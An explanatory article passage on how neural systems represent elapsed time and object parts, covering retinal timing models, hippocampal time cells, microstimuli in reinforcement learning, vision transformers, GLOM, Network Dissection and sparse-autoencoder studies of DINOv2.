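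To explain this, Ebert and colleagues built a model in which an OFF amacrine cell inhibits the ganglion cell during the dark flashes and briefly afterwards, which delays the burst. The synapse (the connection between the two cells) weakens with use. Fast flashes reduce the inhibitory current by about 30% and slow flashes by only about 10%, so the burst comes earlier after fast flashes. Holding the synapse at a constant strength lowered the slope in the model from 1.13 to 0.31.

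The model also predicted that 5 flashes would be too few for the synapse to settle, and that the slope would then fall to 0.63. In recordings it fell from 0.84 to 0.69, less than predicted. Another experiment shows that the retina doesn't measure periods in general. When each dark flash lasted half a period instead of 40 milliseconds, the burst still occurred, but its timing no longer followed the period.

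A weakening synapse is not a temporal filter in the sense used above, because its weight depends on its recent input. Ebert and colleagues conclude that a mechanism based only on excitation from two ON bipolar cells does not fit their results, and suggest that the filters in the network correspond to a mix of bipolar and amacrine cells. This seems a reasonable way to reconcile the findings, since training a network to reproduce only the output does not force it to represent each cell type separately. But the network was trained on salamander data, and the mechanism in salamander retinas may differ from the one in mice. Nobody has yet identified the particular amacrine cells involved, according to *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a review of what these cells do.

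### Learning when food will come

Suppose that a light goes off and food arrives two seconds later. After many repetitions an animal expects the food at about the right time, so some signal in its brain must differ between one second and two seconds after the light went off. Models of conditioning have to specify this signal. Gershman, Moustafa and Ludvig (2014), in *Time representation in reinforcement learning models of the basal ganglia*, compare several proposals. In most of them the animal predicts future reward with a linear readout of time signals $x_t(i)$ and adjusts its weights $w_i$ according to a prediction error:

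$$\hat V_t = \sum_i w_i\, x_t(i), \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat V_t .$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error matters to neuroscientists because the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain resembles $\delta_t$. These neurons fire more when a reward is unexpected and less when an expected reward doesn't come.

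The simplest choice of time signals is the complete serial compound. It has one element per time step, and element $i$ is 1 exactly $i$ steps after the stimulus and 0 otherwise. The elements are the delayed copies $d_{t-i}$, ungrouped, so together they give the exact number of steps since the stimulus.

Ludvig, Sutton and Kehoe proposed a less precise clock in 2008. The stimulus leaves a memory trace $y_t$ that starts at 1 and shrinks by 1.5% per time step. Each of $m$ signals, called microstimuli, responds most strongly when the trace is near a particular height:

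$$x_t(i) = y_t \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left(-\frac{(y_t - i/m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) .$$

The trace falls quickly at first and slowly later, so it spends less time at high levels than at low ones. In one simulation, Gershman and colleagues use 50 microstimuli, $\sigma = 0.08$ and 20 time steps per second. With these values, the microstimulus for height 0.8 peaks after 0.7 seconds, the one for 0.5 after 2.2 seconds and the one for 0.2 after 4.9 seconds. Their widths are about 0.7, 1.0 and 2.4 seconds, measured as the time the trace takes to fall from 0.08 above its value at the peak to 0.08 below it. Neighbouring microstimuli overlap heavily, so many are active at once.

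These clocks predict different dopamine responses. If the food doesn't come, the serial compound predicts a large dip in a single time step, but the recorded dip is fairly small and drawn out. The serial compound also predicts that the response to the food does not depend on how long the animal has waited, because a perfect clock predicts the food equally well after any interval. But in monkeys that waited between 1 and 16 seconds, the response grew with the interval. Microstimuli predict this growth, because late microstimuli are wide and leave more uncertainty about when the food will come.

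An early reward is a less decisive test. The serial compound predicts a large negative error at the usual reward time, but Hollerman and Schultz found almost no change in firing then. Microstimuli can explain this, because the reward starts its own set of microstimuli, which acquire negative weights and cancel the prediction left over from the light. But Daw and colleagues explain it without microstimuli. In their model, the animal infers which hidden state it is in, "waiting for food" or "between trials", and after an early reward it infers that it is between trials.

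### Cells that fire at different delays

Recordings also give more direct evidence that neurons signal elapsed time. Gershman and colleagues describe groups of neurons in the putamen, part of the basal ganglia, whose activity followed different time courses after a cue. The groups that peaked later also had broader responses, as expected of microstimuli.

In the hippocampus, time cells fire one after another during an empty delay, each at its own time. Cao, Bladon and colleagues (2022), in *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed*, recorded these cells in four rats that had to remember an object while running on a treadmill for eight seconds. Late time cells had long appeared to fire over wider intervals than early ones, but averaging across trials could produce this appearance if a cell fired briefly at a slightly different moment on each trial.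 Cao and colleagues estimated the timing separately for each trial and found that it did vary more for late cells. After they accounted for this variation, the interval over which a cell fired on a single trial still grew in proportion to how late it fired.

The delays of the 131 cells were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. In an idealised version the peak times are

$$t_n = t_0\, b^n ,$$

for instance 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. About as many cells cover the interval from half a second to one second as cover the interval from four seconds to eight.

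Microstimuli also become wider and sparser with time, but their centres are evenly spaced along an exponentially decaying trace, so the number that peak per second falls exponentially with delay. If the centres were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, it would fall as $1/t$. Cao and colleagues found that an exponential distribution of peak times fitted the rat data less well than logarithmic spacing. Time cells in the hippocampus therefore seem to be spaced differently from microstimuli, though there could still be microstimuli in the basal ganglia.

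Temporal context cells hold elapsed time in a coarser form. They change their firing soon after an event and then return to normal exponentially, some within a fraction of a second and others much more slowly. A single cell of this kind signals little more than "something happened recently". But the difference between two of them can pick out a delay. With time constants of 2 seconds and 1 second,

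$$e^{-t/2} - e^{-t}$$

is 0 at the event, peaks after about 1.4 seconds and then fades. With time constants of 4 and 2 seconds the peak comes after 2.8 seconds. So a later layer could build time windows out of signals that all start at the same moment, using only subtraction.

Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural population dynamics and temporal context cells in macaque medial parietal cortex*, report a range of time constants in monkeys that watched eight-second films and then chose which of two frames had come first. The monkeys were right more often when neural activity during the choice more closely resembled activity during the film, which links the signals to the monkeys' judgments of order. This is less direct evidence for a clock than the treadmill experiment, because a film changes from second to second and can cause gradual changes in activity by itself.

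### Narrow windows and wide ones

Suppose the two light sensors in the shadow example are 4 centimetres apart. With windows of 100 milliseconds, we might learn that the light dropped at the left sensor 100 to 200 milliseconds ago and at the right one within the last 100. The shadow then took between 0 and 200 milliseconds to cross, so we know only that its speed was above 20 centimetres per second. With windows of 10 milliseconds, we might learn that the light dropped at the left sensor 120 to 130 milliseconds ago and at the right one 20 to 30, which puts the speed between 36 and 44 centimetres per second. But each sensor now needs 30 windows instead of 3 to cover the same 300 milliseconds, and a layer with one unit for every pair of windows needs 900 units instead of 9.

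Narrow windows also make learning slow, because each weight learns only from events at its own delay. To cover a wait of 16 seconds at 20 steps per second, the serial compound needs 320 weights, compared with 50 for the microstimuli above. If the food arrives at a random moment within half a second, each element in that period coincides with it in only one trial in ten. A window half a second wide would learn from every trial, but could locate the food only to within half a second.

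More weights don't always require more data, however. McIntosh and colleagues' network had about 150,000 parameters, compared with about 4,000 for the single-filter models, but it predicted new responses better when trained on 25 minutes of recordings than a single-filter model did when trained on 60. McIntosh and colleagues suspect that the layered design and the sharing of weights across positions kept the network from fitting noise. Weights for different delays are not shared this way, so the result is less reassuring about narrow time windows than about large networks in general.

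Windows that widen with delay give less precise timing, but *A time-causal and time-recursive scale-covariant scale-space representation of temporal signals* points out that they can save a lot of hardware. In a chain of leaky integrators that each have a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the average delays add up, so a delay of 20 seconds takes 1,000 stages. If the time constant instead starts at 20 milliseconds and doubles at each stage, 10 stages are enough. The standard deviation of the delay is about 0.6 seconds in the long chain and nearly 12 seconds in the short one.

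Logarithmic spacing can also help a network recognise a sequence of events at a speed it has never encountered. If the sequence runs at half speed, every delay doubles. Since $\log 2t = \log t + \log 2$, the whole pattern of activity moves along the row of time cells by a fixed number of places without changing shape, so a network that applies the same weights at every place can still recognise it. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* builds deep networks on time cells and temporal context cells to achieve this kind of generalization.

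The timing of a filter's response can also depend on how far the light dropped, as well as when it dropped. Ganglion cells fire sooner after a large change in brightness than after a small one. In Tanaka and colleagues' analysis, a drop in brightness first excites the cell through a fast OFF pathway and then inhibits it through a slow ON pathway. A larger drop strengthens the late inhibition, which cuts off the end of the response and makes it peak earlier. A later layer that received only the time of this peak would respond to a deep shadow as if it had arrived earlier, unless it also received a signal for how far the light dropped.

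A fixed set of time windows, however they are spaced, cannot represent an event older than its longest delay. In the retina models that limit is 400 milliseconds, but real retinas adapt to changes in contrast over many seconds. McIntosh and colleagues added a recurrent layer, which takes its own past activity as input, with a history of 10 seconds. The model predicted responses to natural scenes no better than before, but its output now adapted over a few seconds when the contrast changed suddenly.

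## How can a network tell that a pixel belongs to a dog's nose?

A dark pixel looks the same on a nose, on a tyre and in a shadow. The information needed to tell these apart is in the surrounding pixels, just as it was in earlier readings for the light sensor.

### A wider view at every layer

A convolutional network gathers the surroundings gradually. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum over a small square of pixels, often 3 × 3, and each unit in the next layer does the same with the outputs of the first. The area of the picture that can affect a unit is called its receptive field. If layer $l$ has filters $k_l$ wide and its inputs lie $s_{l-1}$ pixels apart, the width of the receptive field is

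$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, s_{l-1}, \qquad r_0 = 1 .$$

Eight layers of 3 × 3 filters give a receptive field only 17 pixels wide. Most networks therefore shrink the grid between some layers, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block (pooling). If a network pools after the second, fourth and sixth layers, the receptive field after the eighth is 68 pixels wide.

Suppose the dog's nose is 40 pixels wide and our pixel lies near its centre. After two layers, the receptive field is 5 pixels wide and contains only dark pixels, as it would in the middle of a tyre. After four layers, it is 14 pixels wide and may include the edge of a nostril. After eight, it contains the whole nose and some of the muzzle. The survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) notes that in practice a unit's receptive field is smaller than the one calculated from filter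 sizes.

A later unit can then detect a combination of features. Suppose earlier units signal "dark blob here", "fur on both sides" and "two eyes above", each as 0 or 1. A ReLU unit that adds the three with a bias of −2 is positive only if all of them are present. A tyre provides only the first, so the unit outputs 0. It also outputs 0 for a dog's nose in a close-up that cuts off the eyes. A bias of −1 would fix that, but the unit would then respond to a black button on a fur coat.

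### Patches that exchange information

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and computes one activation vector for each. In every layer, a step called attention adds to the vector at patch $x$ a weighted average of information from all the patches:

$$h_x \leftarrow h_x + \sum_y w_{xy}\, V h_y, \qquad w_{xy} = \frac{e^{\langle Q h_x,\, K h_y\rangle}}{\sum_z e^{\langle Q h_x,\, K h_z\rangle}} .$$

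Training sets the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and each layer has several sets of them, called heads, whose results it adds together.

The receptive field is therefore the whole picture from the first layer on. The network still needs depth, because at first the vector for a patch on the dog's eye holds little more than colours and edges. The nose patch can't receive the information that there is an eye there until some layer has computed it. *LSA-PAST* (2026) summarises earlier studies as finding that early layers hold colour, texture and simple edges, middle layers join parts into objects, and late layers relate objects across the picture. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) used probes to measure two steps of such a sequence in a 12-layer transformer. Boundaries were easiest to read out at layer 5 and distance from the camera at layer 8. Both became harder to read out at layer 12, where the network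 specialises in naming the picture's category.

The eyes are more useful evidence for the nose if the network can tell that both belong to the same animal. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe that multiplies the vectors of two patches together and predicts whether both lie on one object. It was right more than 90% of the time, and removing the same-object signal from the activations made the network perform worse. However, *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) shows that the probability that the probe links two patches of the same object falls roughly exponentially as they get further apart, down to a floor above zero. The distance over which it falls doesn't increase for larger objects. The signal that remains at long distances follows the object's category, so the probe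 links two different dogs more readily than a dog and a car. The network therefore links the nose to the eyes more reliably than to the tail, and may also link it to another dog's nose.

Some vision transformers trained on unlabelled pictures, such as the DINO family, also give matching parts of different animals similar vectors. *Fine-Grained Image-Text Correspondence with Cost Aggregation for Open-Vocabulary Part Segmentation* (2025) shows the main directions of variation in DINO's vectors as colours. In a picture of two cats, both heads come out red, both torsos blue and both sets of legs green. *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) makes such groups more explicit by passing information between patches through a few extra vectors, called registers, that belong to no patch. Its part groupings overlap with the correct regions by 12 percentage points more than those of earlier methods.

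Pixels at the edge of the nose remain difficult because their patch also contains fur. In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar and Gupta (2026) examined over 26,000 patches on objects and found that part assignments were less confident for patches straddling a boundary between parts. To address this, they first find boundaries in the pixels and then average DINO's vectors within each region.

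### Nose, head, dog and scene at once

The pixel belongs to a nose, a head, a dog and a scene at once. Data sets of labelled pictures reflect this. In the data set that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled for *Network Dissection*, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". But these labels don't record which leg belongs to which cat. To represent that, the network needs something like a tree, with the nose under the head and the head under the dog. The tree is different for every picture, while the network's connections stay the same.

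An earlier design, capsules, reserved a group of neurons for each type of part in each region of the picture. Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, points out that this forces a choice about whether parts that look alike, such as an eye and a car headlight, should share a capsule. If they do, the capsule can't predict whether the whole is a face or a car. If they don't, the network can't use what it learns about how a pair of eyes fits into a face to learn how a pair of headlights fits into a car.

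Hinton instead proposes GLOM, which he calls an imaginary system. Every location has a column of about five vectors, one per level. At our pixel, these could stand for nostril, nose, head, dog and scene. All the locations on the nose should settle on the same vector at the nose level, and all those on the dog on the same vector at the dog level. Hinton calls a group of equal vectors an island. Islands replace the tree, since the nose is part of the dog if its island lies inside the dog's island at a higher level.

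At each time step, the vector $e_x^{\ell}$ for location $x$ and level $\ell$ becomes a weighted average of four contributions:

$$e_x^{\ell} \leftarrow \alpha_1 f_{\uparrow}\!\left(e_x^{\ell-1}\right) + \alpha_2 f_{\downarrow}\!\left(e_x^{\ell+1}, x\right) + \alpha_3\, e_x^{\ell} + \alpha_4 \sum_y w_{xy}\, e_y^{\ell} .$$

- The bottom-up network $f_{\uparrow}$ predicts the whole from the part ("this looks like a nostril, so it is probably on a nose").
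- The top-down network $f_{\downarrow}$ predicts the part from the whole and the location ("this is the lower middle of a dog's head, so expect a nose").
- The previous value of the vector keeps it from changing abruptly.
- Attention pulls it towards similar vectors at the same level nearby.

Every point on the head has the same head vector, but the prediction one level down must differ from point to point, so $f_{\downarrow}$ takes the location as an input. Hinton's simplest illustration is a row of four pixels whose brightness changes steadily. The same code $(a, b)$ is stored at all four, and $ax + b$ gives the brightness of the pixel at position $x$.

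The attention weights $w_{xy}$ are proportional to $e^{\beta \langle e_x, e_y\rangle}$, so they depend only on how well the vectors already match. Suppose all vectors have length 2 and $\beta$ is 1. A neighbour with the same vector gets about 55 times the weight of a neighbour whose vector is at right angles ($e^4$ against $e^0$), so small patches of agreement grow into islands. A location at the edge of the nose can temporarily represent both possibilities by holding the average of the "nose" and "muzzle" vectors. If these two vectors are at right angles and equally long, their average has a cosine of 0.71 with each, which is far closer than an unrelated vector would be in a space of many dimensions.

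Hinton argues that each location on the dog needs its own copy of the dog vector while the islands are still forming, even though this looks wasteful, because each location has to reconcile its neighbours' vectors with those at its own levels above and below. The vectors also include the object's position and orientation, so two dogs of the same breed standing side by side can form two islands.

### What later systems achieved

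In *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts*, Culp, Sabour and Hinton (2022) built a simplified version of GLOM with two levels. Its input is a list of ellipses with their exact positions and shapes, and every object consists of five ellipses. An ellipse alone could be an eye, a nose or part of a sheep, so only the arrangement identifies the whole. Trained on 500,000 labelled examples, the system learned to separate two overlapping objects and form an island for each, but it failed without attention. On a single object drawn from 20 types, its errors were more than a hundred times smaller than those of an ordinary network with over twice as many parameters, although that network always received the ellipses in a fixed order. Culp and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their system with a transformer, and that they have yet to use pixels or train without labels.

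Agglomerator, the network presented in *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (Garau, Bisagno and colleagues, 2022), takes pixels as input. On small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection, its vectors showed little agreement at the lowest of five levels, formed islands of similar vectors for different parts at the middle levels, and formed just two islands, object and background, at the top. It misclassified 11% of pictures in CIFAR-10 and 41% in CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The evidence for the islands is weaker than for the error rates, because it consists of a handful of example pictures that were not compared with part labels. Classification did not depend on attention, since the error after a shorter training run was 12.8% with attention and 12.7% without it.

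Modi and Rawat (2024), in *Asynchronous Perception Machine for Test Time Training*, reported first evidence for another idea in GLOM, that one shared network can produce the vector for any location when given that location as input. But Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, write that an implementation of GLOM has remained elusive. They had assumed that the inner layers of a transformer encode part-whole hierarchies on their own, but found that this was wrong. Their new system is designed to keep a fixed angle between a part's vector and its whole's vector. It produces a five-level grouping of a face, but they leave the measurements to a later paper. So there is good evidence that GLOM's islands can resolve ambiguous parts in a toy world, but little evidence yet that they mark the nose in a photograph.

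An alternative approach uses slots instead of islands. Slots are a fixed number of vectors that each summarise one group of patches. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (2026) stacks two levels of them. One version finds objects and then divides each into parts, and the other finds parts and then assigns them to objects. Unlike GLOM, both require the number of slots to be set in advance.

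### Parts that can only add up

The search for parts is older than these networks. Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the Parts of Objects by Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, arranged photographs of faces as the columns of a matrix $X$ and approximated it as

$$X \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0, \quad H \ge 0 .$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern of pixels, and $H$ contains the amount of each pattern in each face. Since no entry is negative, one pattern can't cancel out what another adds. Many of the learned patterns were local and resembled eyes, noses and mouths, whereas methods that allow subtraction produced patterns that looked like ghostly whole faces.

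The constraint alone doesn't guarantee that the patterns will be parts. Suppose three pictures have the values (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) at two pixels, the first on the nose and the second on an eye. The patterns "nose only", (1, 0), and "eye only", (0, 1), reproduce them exactly. The patterns (2, 1) and (1, 2) also do, because a third of each adds up to (1, 1). Adding a picture with a nose and no eye, (1, 0), and another with an eye and no nose, (0, 1), rules out these mixed patterns, which can't reproduce either new picture under the constraint.

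*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) turned this into general conditions for finding the correct parts. Each picture must be a sum of parts, and each part must appear in one of several positions. Every part in every position needs at least one pixel that nothing else lights up. The pictures must also include all combinations of positions. The paper tested the factorisation on 256 stick figures with four limbs, where each limb was in one of four positions. The factorisation found the limbs, but the torso, which never moves, left traces in the limb patterns.

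Photographs of dogs don't meet these conditions, since a nose nearly always appears with a head. A more basic problem is that a column of $W$ refers to fixed pixels, so it can represent "nose" only if all the noses are in the same place, as in aligned portraits. Later researchers therefore applied the method to activation vectors, which can be similar for noses in different places. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups the method with clustering and SAEs, as ways to approximate activations with a dictionary.

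### Counting part detectors

*Network Dissection* takes the opposite route and starts from a list of 1,197 labelled concepts, 234 of them parts. For each unit of a convolutional network, Bau and colleagues find the threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarge the map of those positions to the size of the picture and compare it with the pixels labelled, say, "nose". The score is the overlap divided by the combined area:

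$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|\text{unit active} \cap \text{labelled nose}|}{|\text{unit active} \cup \text{labelled nose}|} .$$

A unit counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it if they share 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

In a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also list what people saw in the units of AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, here trained to recognise places. The counts cover units whose description other people confirmed:

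| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |

Part units appear only from the third layer, as we would expect if they need a wide receptive field. People accepted the method's automatic labels for 71% to 85% of them, depending on the layer. There are few part units, which is not very surprising in a network trained to recognise places, because a whole object such as a bed is already part of a scene such as a bedroom. The training task shapes what the units detect. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the network on ImageNet, a collection with many dog breeds, several units became dog detectors. When they retrained an ImageNet network to recognise places, two dog units became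 detectors for horses and cows.

Bau and colleagues then tested whether single units detect concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They multiplied the 256 outputs of the last convolutional layer by a random rotation, so each new unit mixed all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. The rotation destroys no information, because a following layer can undo it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the layers above, which reached 51.7% accuracy on the rotated units and 51.9% on the original ones.

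The test shows that training had lined up many concepts with individual units, which a random choice of directions would not do. It also shows that a low count of such units is weak evidence that a layer lacks those concepts. A layer with no nose unit may still hold the nose signal in a direction that combines many units, as in the example from Shi and colleagues with two features rotated by 45 degrees.

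### One part per filter

Another option is to train the network so that part units appear. Each filter in a convolutional network produces a map of its responses across the picture. According to Zhang and Zhu, an ordinary filter in a late layer often responds to several parts, such as an animal's head and its tail. They describe an extra loss term that discourages this. It compares each filter's map with a set of templates, each with its peak at a different location, and rewards high mutual information between maps and templates:

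$$I(\text{map}; \text{template}) = H(\text{template}) - H(\text{template} \mid \text{map}) .$$

The second term is small when the map shows clearly which template fits, so the filter should respond strongly in one place. It should not respond to pictures of other categories. The loss assigns a part to each filter during training, so nobody has to label any parts. For animals, the part is usually on the head.

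The method assumes that a filter that responds in many places has detected a texture rather than a part. This works for noses, since a dog has only one. Zhang and Zhu argue that the left and right eyes can have different filters because their surroundings differ. It is less clear how the loss would treat parts that repeat many times, such as a centipede's legs.

A related method splits each filter's responses after training, without changing the network, and gives each recurring part its own node in a graph. With only three labelled examples of a part, the method used these nodes to locate it in new pictures with about a third less error than the next best method.

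### A dictionary for DINOv2

Fel and colleagues' study of DINOv2 is the largest attempt so far to list what a vision transformer represents at each patch. DINOv2 computes a vector of 768 numbers for each of 256 patches, plus five vectors that belong to no patch (a summary vector and four registers). Fel and colleagues trained an SAE on 1.4 million pictures, with 32,000 latents that they call concepts. The SAE can use only 8 latents per vector, and each latent's direction has to be an average of real activation vectors. Even with these restrictions, it reproduces over 88% of the variance.

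They then asked which latents matter for which task. If a task's output is a linear readout with weights $b$, and latent $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activation $z_i$, its importance is

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}[z_i]\, \langle b, d_i \rangle ,$$

its average contribution to the output. Naming the object draws on a wide range of latents. Outlining objects is much narrower, and all of its 50 most important latents are active along contours, such as the edges of ears or towers. Estimating distance relies on three groups, for converging lines, for shadows and for changes between sharp and blurred texture.

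For many object categories, one of the most important latents is active everywhere except on the object. One such "Elsewhere" latent is active on the grass around a rabbit and inactive on the rabbit. It also turns off when the rabbit is removed, so it doesn't simply detect grass. To check this, Fel and colleagues hid random parts of each picture in 8,000 ways and recorded the latent's activation, which depended most on the region containing the animal. This result fits two interpretations. Fel and colleagues take the latent to mean "not the object, but the object exists", but concede that it might instead be evidence about the object spread over other patches.

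On the first reading, this is the partition identity again:

$$1_{\text{rabbit in the picture}} = 1_{\text{rabbit on this patch}} + 1_{\text{rabbit elsewhere}} .$$

*Network Dissection* would mislabel such a latent, probably as "grass", because it labels a unit by the pixels where the unit is active. Similarly, a latent that is active at the nose patch may carry information about a distant part of the picture.

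Some information about the whole scene is stored separately, in the registers. In a blog post about the study, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report hundreds of latents that are active only on the registers and represent properties such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style. GLOM would instead store a scene vector at every location.

### Regions instead of directions

An SAE is based on the assumption that an activation vector is a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions, each of which can have any strength. Fel and colleagues found that their dictionary only partly fits this assumption. Some of its directions are more similar to each other than those in a random dictionary, and latents important for the same task cluster together. Within one image, the activation vectors also change smoothly from patch to patch, even after position information is removed.

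They propose that concepts are regions around landmarks. A rabbit patch could combine a point near "rabbit" in a region for animals, a point near "brown" in one for colours and a point near "fluffy" in one for textures. Formally,

$$h = \sum_{g} \sum_{i \in g} \lambda_i\, a_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i \in g} \lambda_i = 1 ,$$

where $g$ runs over the few groups in use and the $a_i$ are the landmarks. Within a group, the landmarks behave much like alternatives, because more "rabbit" means less of every other animal. Across groups, the contributions add up.

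Attention produces vectors of this form. The weights $w_{xy}$ in one head are positive and sum to 1, so the head's output is a weighted average of the vectors it computes from the patches. The layer then adds the heads' outputs together. This describes only a single attention step, and the full activation vector also includes what earlier layers and other kinds of layer have added.

The measurements support this proposal but don't prove it, and Fel and colleagues call it a working hypothesis. About ten landmarks per picture reconstruct its patches as well as the SAE or better, but fitting landmarks to one picture is easier than fitting a dictionary shared by all of them. Points on a straight line between two activation vectors soon leave the area where real vectors lie. This is expected if the vectors form a sum of regions, but it is also expected for many other curved arrangements.

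If "nose" is a direction, strengthening it at a patch should keep increasing the signal, whereas if it is a region, the effect should level off once the patch's vector reaches that region. Under the region view, pushing the vector further should produce one unlike any the network normally computes.

Activation vectors alone also aren't enough to determine which regions were added to form a sum. For example, the interval from 0 to 3 is the sum of the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 2, but also of two intervals from 0 to 1.5. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and each head's output to narrow down the possibilities.

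## How can later layers separate "dog" from "dog nose"?

Suppose a layer represents "dog" and "dog nose", and the next layer needs each signal separately. We can test whether it gets them with four kinds of picture: one with neither a dog nor a dog nose, one of a dog seen from behind, one of a dog with its nose visible, and one of a dog nose without a dog, such as a rubber nose on a child's costume. The "dog" signal should be active only in the two pictures with a dog, and the "nose" signal only in the two with a visible nose.

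### Reading two overlapping directions

For simplicity, let one activation vector with two entries describe the whole picture:

$$h = c_{\text{dog}}\, d + c_{\text{nose}}\, n, \qquad d = (1, 0), \quad n = (0.6, 0.8) .$$

The directions overlap, since $\langle d, n\rangle = 0.6$. The table gives three linear readouts for the four pictures:

| Picture | $h$ | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | (0, 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
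| No dog | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog from behind | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog with its nose visible | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Nose without a dog | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

A readout along the dog direction, (1, 0), also picks up the nose. A threshold of 0.8 would still sort these four pictures correctly, but a dog half hidden by a hedge, with a coefficient of 0.5, would give a lower value than the rubber nose. The readout (1, −0.75) is at right angles to $n$, so it returns only the dog coefficient. Similarly, (0, 1.25) returns only the nose coefficient.

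Exact readouts exist whenever the directions are linearly independent, meaning none of them is a weighted sum of the others. But if two directions of length 1 meet at an angle $\theta$, the exact readout has length $1/\sin\theta$, and it multiplies random noise in the activations by the same factor. The factor is 1.25 here, where the angle is 53 degrees, but it would be 5.8 at 10 degrees and 57 at 1 degree.

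A layer with more features than dimensions can't make all its feature directions linearly independent, but a ReLU can partly make up for this. Shi and colleagues show that when two features share a single dimension, every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of it if the features are rare enough. One way to allow this is to store the features with opposite signs, like the dog heads and car fronts in the earlier example. This would work for "dog" and "submarine" but not for "dog" and "dog nose", which would cancel out in every picture of a dog's face.

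### Conjunctions, alternatives and position

A linear readout recovers only what an earlier layer has already added to the vector. Suppose the vector contains "dark round patch" ($x$) and "surrounded by muzzle fur" ($y$), but not yet "dog nose". No weighted sum plus a constant is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The case with neither feature forces the constant to be 0, and the cases with one feature then force both weights to be 0. A single ReLU unit can do it:

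$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1) .$$

A general concept needs an OR instead, since a dog's nose can be black or pink. If $x$ and $y$ now stand for the two variants, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$ is 1 when at least one is present. If the variants never occur together, $x + y$ is enough.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) computes AND as the minimum of its inputs, OR as the maximum, and NOT as $1 - x$. ReLU units can compute all of these; for example, $\min(x, y) = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. The paper also shows that one hidden layer can compute any rule on $m$ on-off signals by giving each of the $2^m$ possible input patterns its own unit. Three signals need 8 units, but twenty need over a million, so a network that handles many signals has to build its rules in steps or share units between rules.

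Decomposing a signal in steps only works if the signals passed between layers are clean enough. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) distinguishes features that a threshold can separate from features whose readout is always within a small error $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. Suppose a feature reads between 0.51 and 1 when present and between 0 and 0.5 when absent. A threshold at 0.505 separates the two cases. But a ReLU unit computing the conjunction of two such features outputs only $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.51 + 0.51 - 1) = 0.02$ when both are weakly present, and can output $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 0.5 - 1) = 0.5$ when one is strongly present and the other is absent. Hänni and colleagues proved that for some features that a threshold can separate, no layer of ReLU units can make the conjunction separable. If both readouts are within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1, the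 error of the conjunction is at most $2\varepsilon$.

The order of the steps matters too. Taking the largest value over a region, as pooling does, is an OR over positions, so it keeps "there is a nose here somewhere" and discards where. Consider a picture of a dog seen from behind, next to a fox that faces the camera. If the network combines "dog" and "nose" at each position $p$ and then pools, it computes

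$$\max_p \min(\text{dog}_p, \text{nose}_p) = 0 .$$

If it pools first and combines afterwards, it computes

$$\min\left(\max_p \text{dog}_p,\ \max_p \text{nose}_p\right) = 1 ,$$

and reports a dog's nose that isn't there. Vision transformers don't pool between layers, but *Geometry without Position* (2026) cites studies in which their deeper layers also tended to lose local structure and position.

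If an image shows two dogs but only one nose, position alone may not be enough to tell which dog the nose belongs to. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* models the vector at each patch as the sum of one part that represents the patch's attributes and another that marks which other patches belong to the same object. A later layer could use the second part to match the nose to the right dog.

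### Dog heads in InceptionV1

The best-known example of such steps in a trained network is the dog-head circuit that *Zoom In* describes in InceptionV1. This network learned to classify ImageNet photographs, including photographs of about a hundred dog breeds, and many of its neurons respond to dogs. Over three layers, one group of neurons detects parts of left-facing dog heads, and a mirrored group detects parts of right-facing ones. The two groups inhibit each other at each step. Neurons in a fourth layer add the two groups' outputs and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

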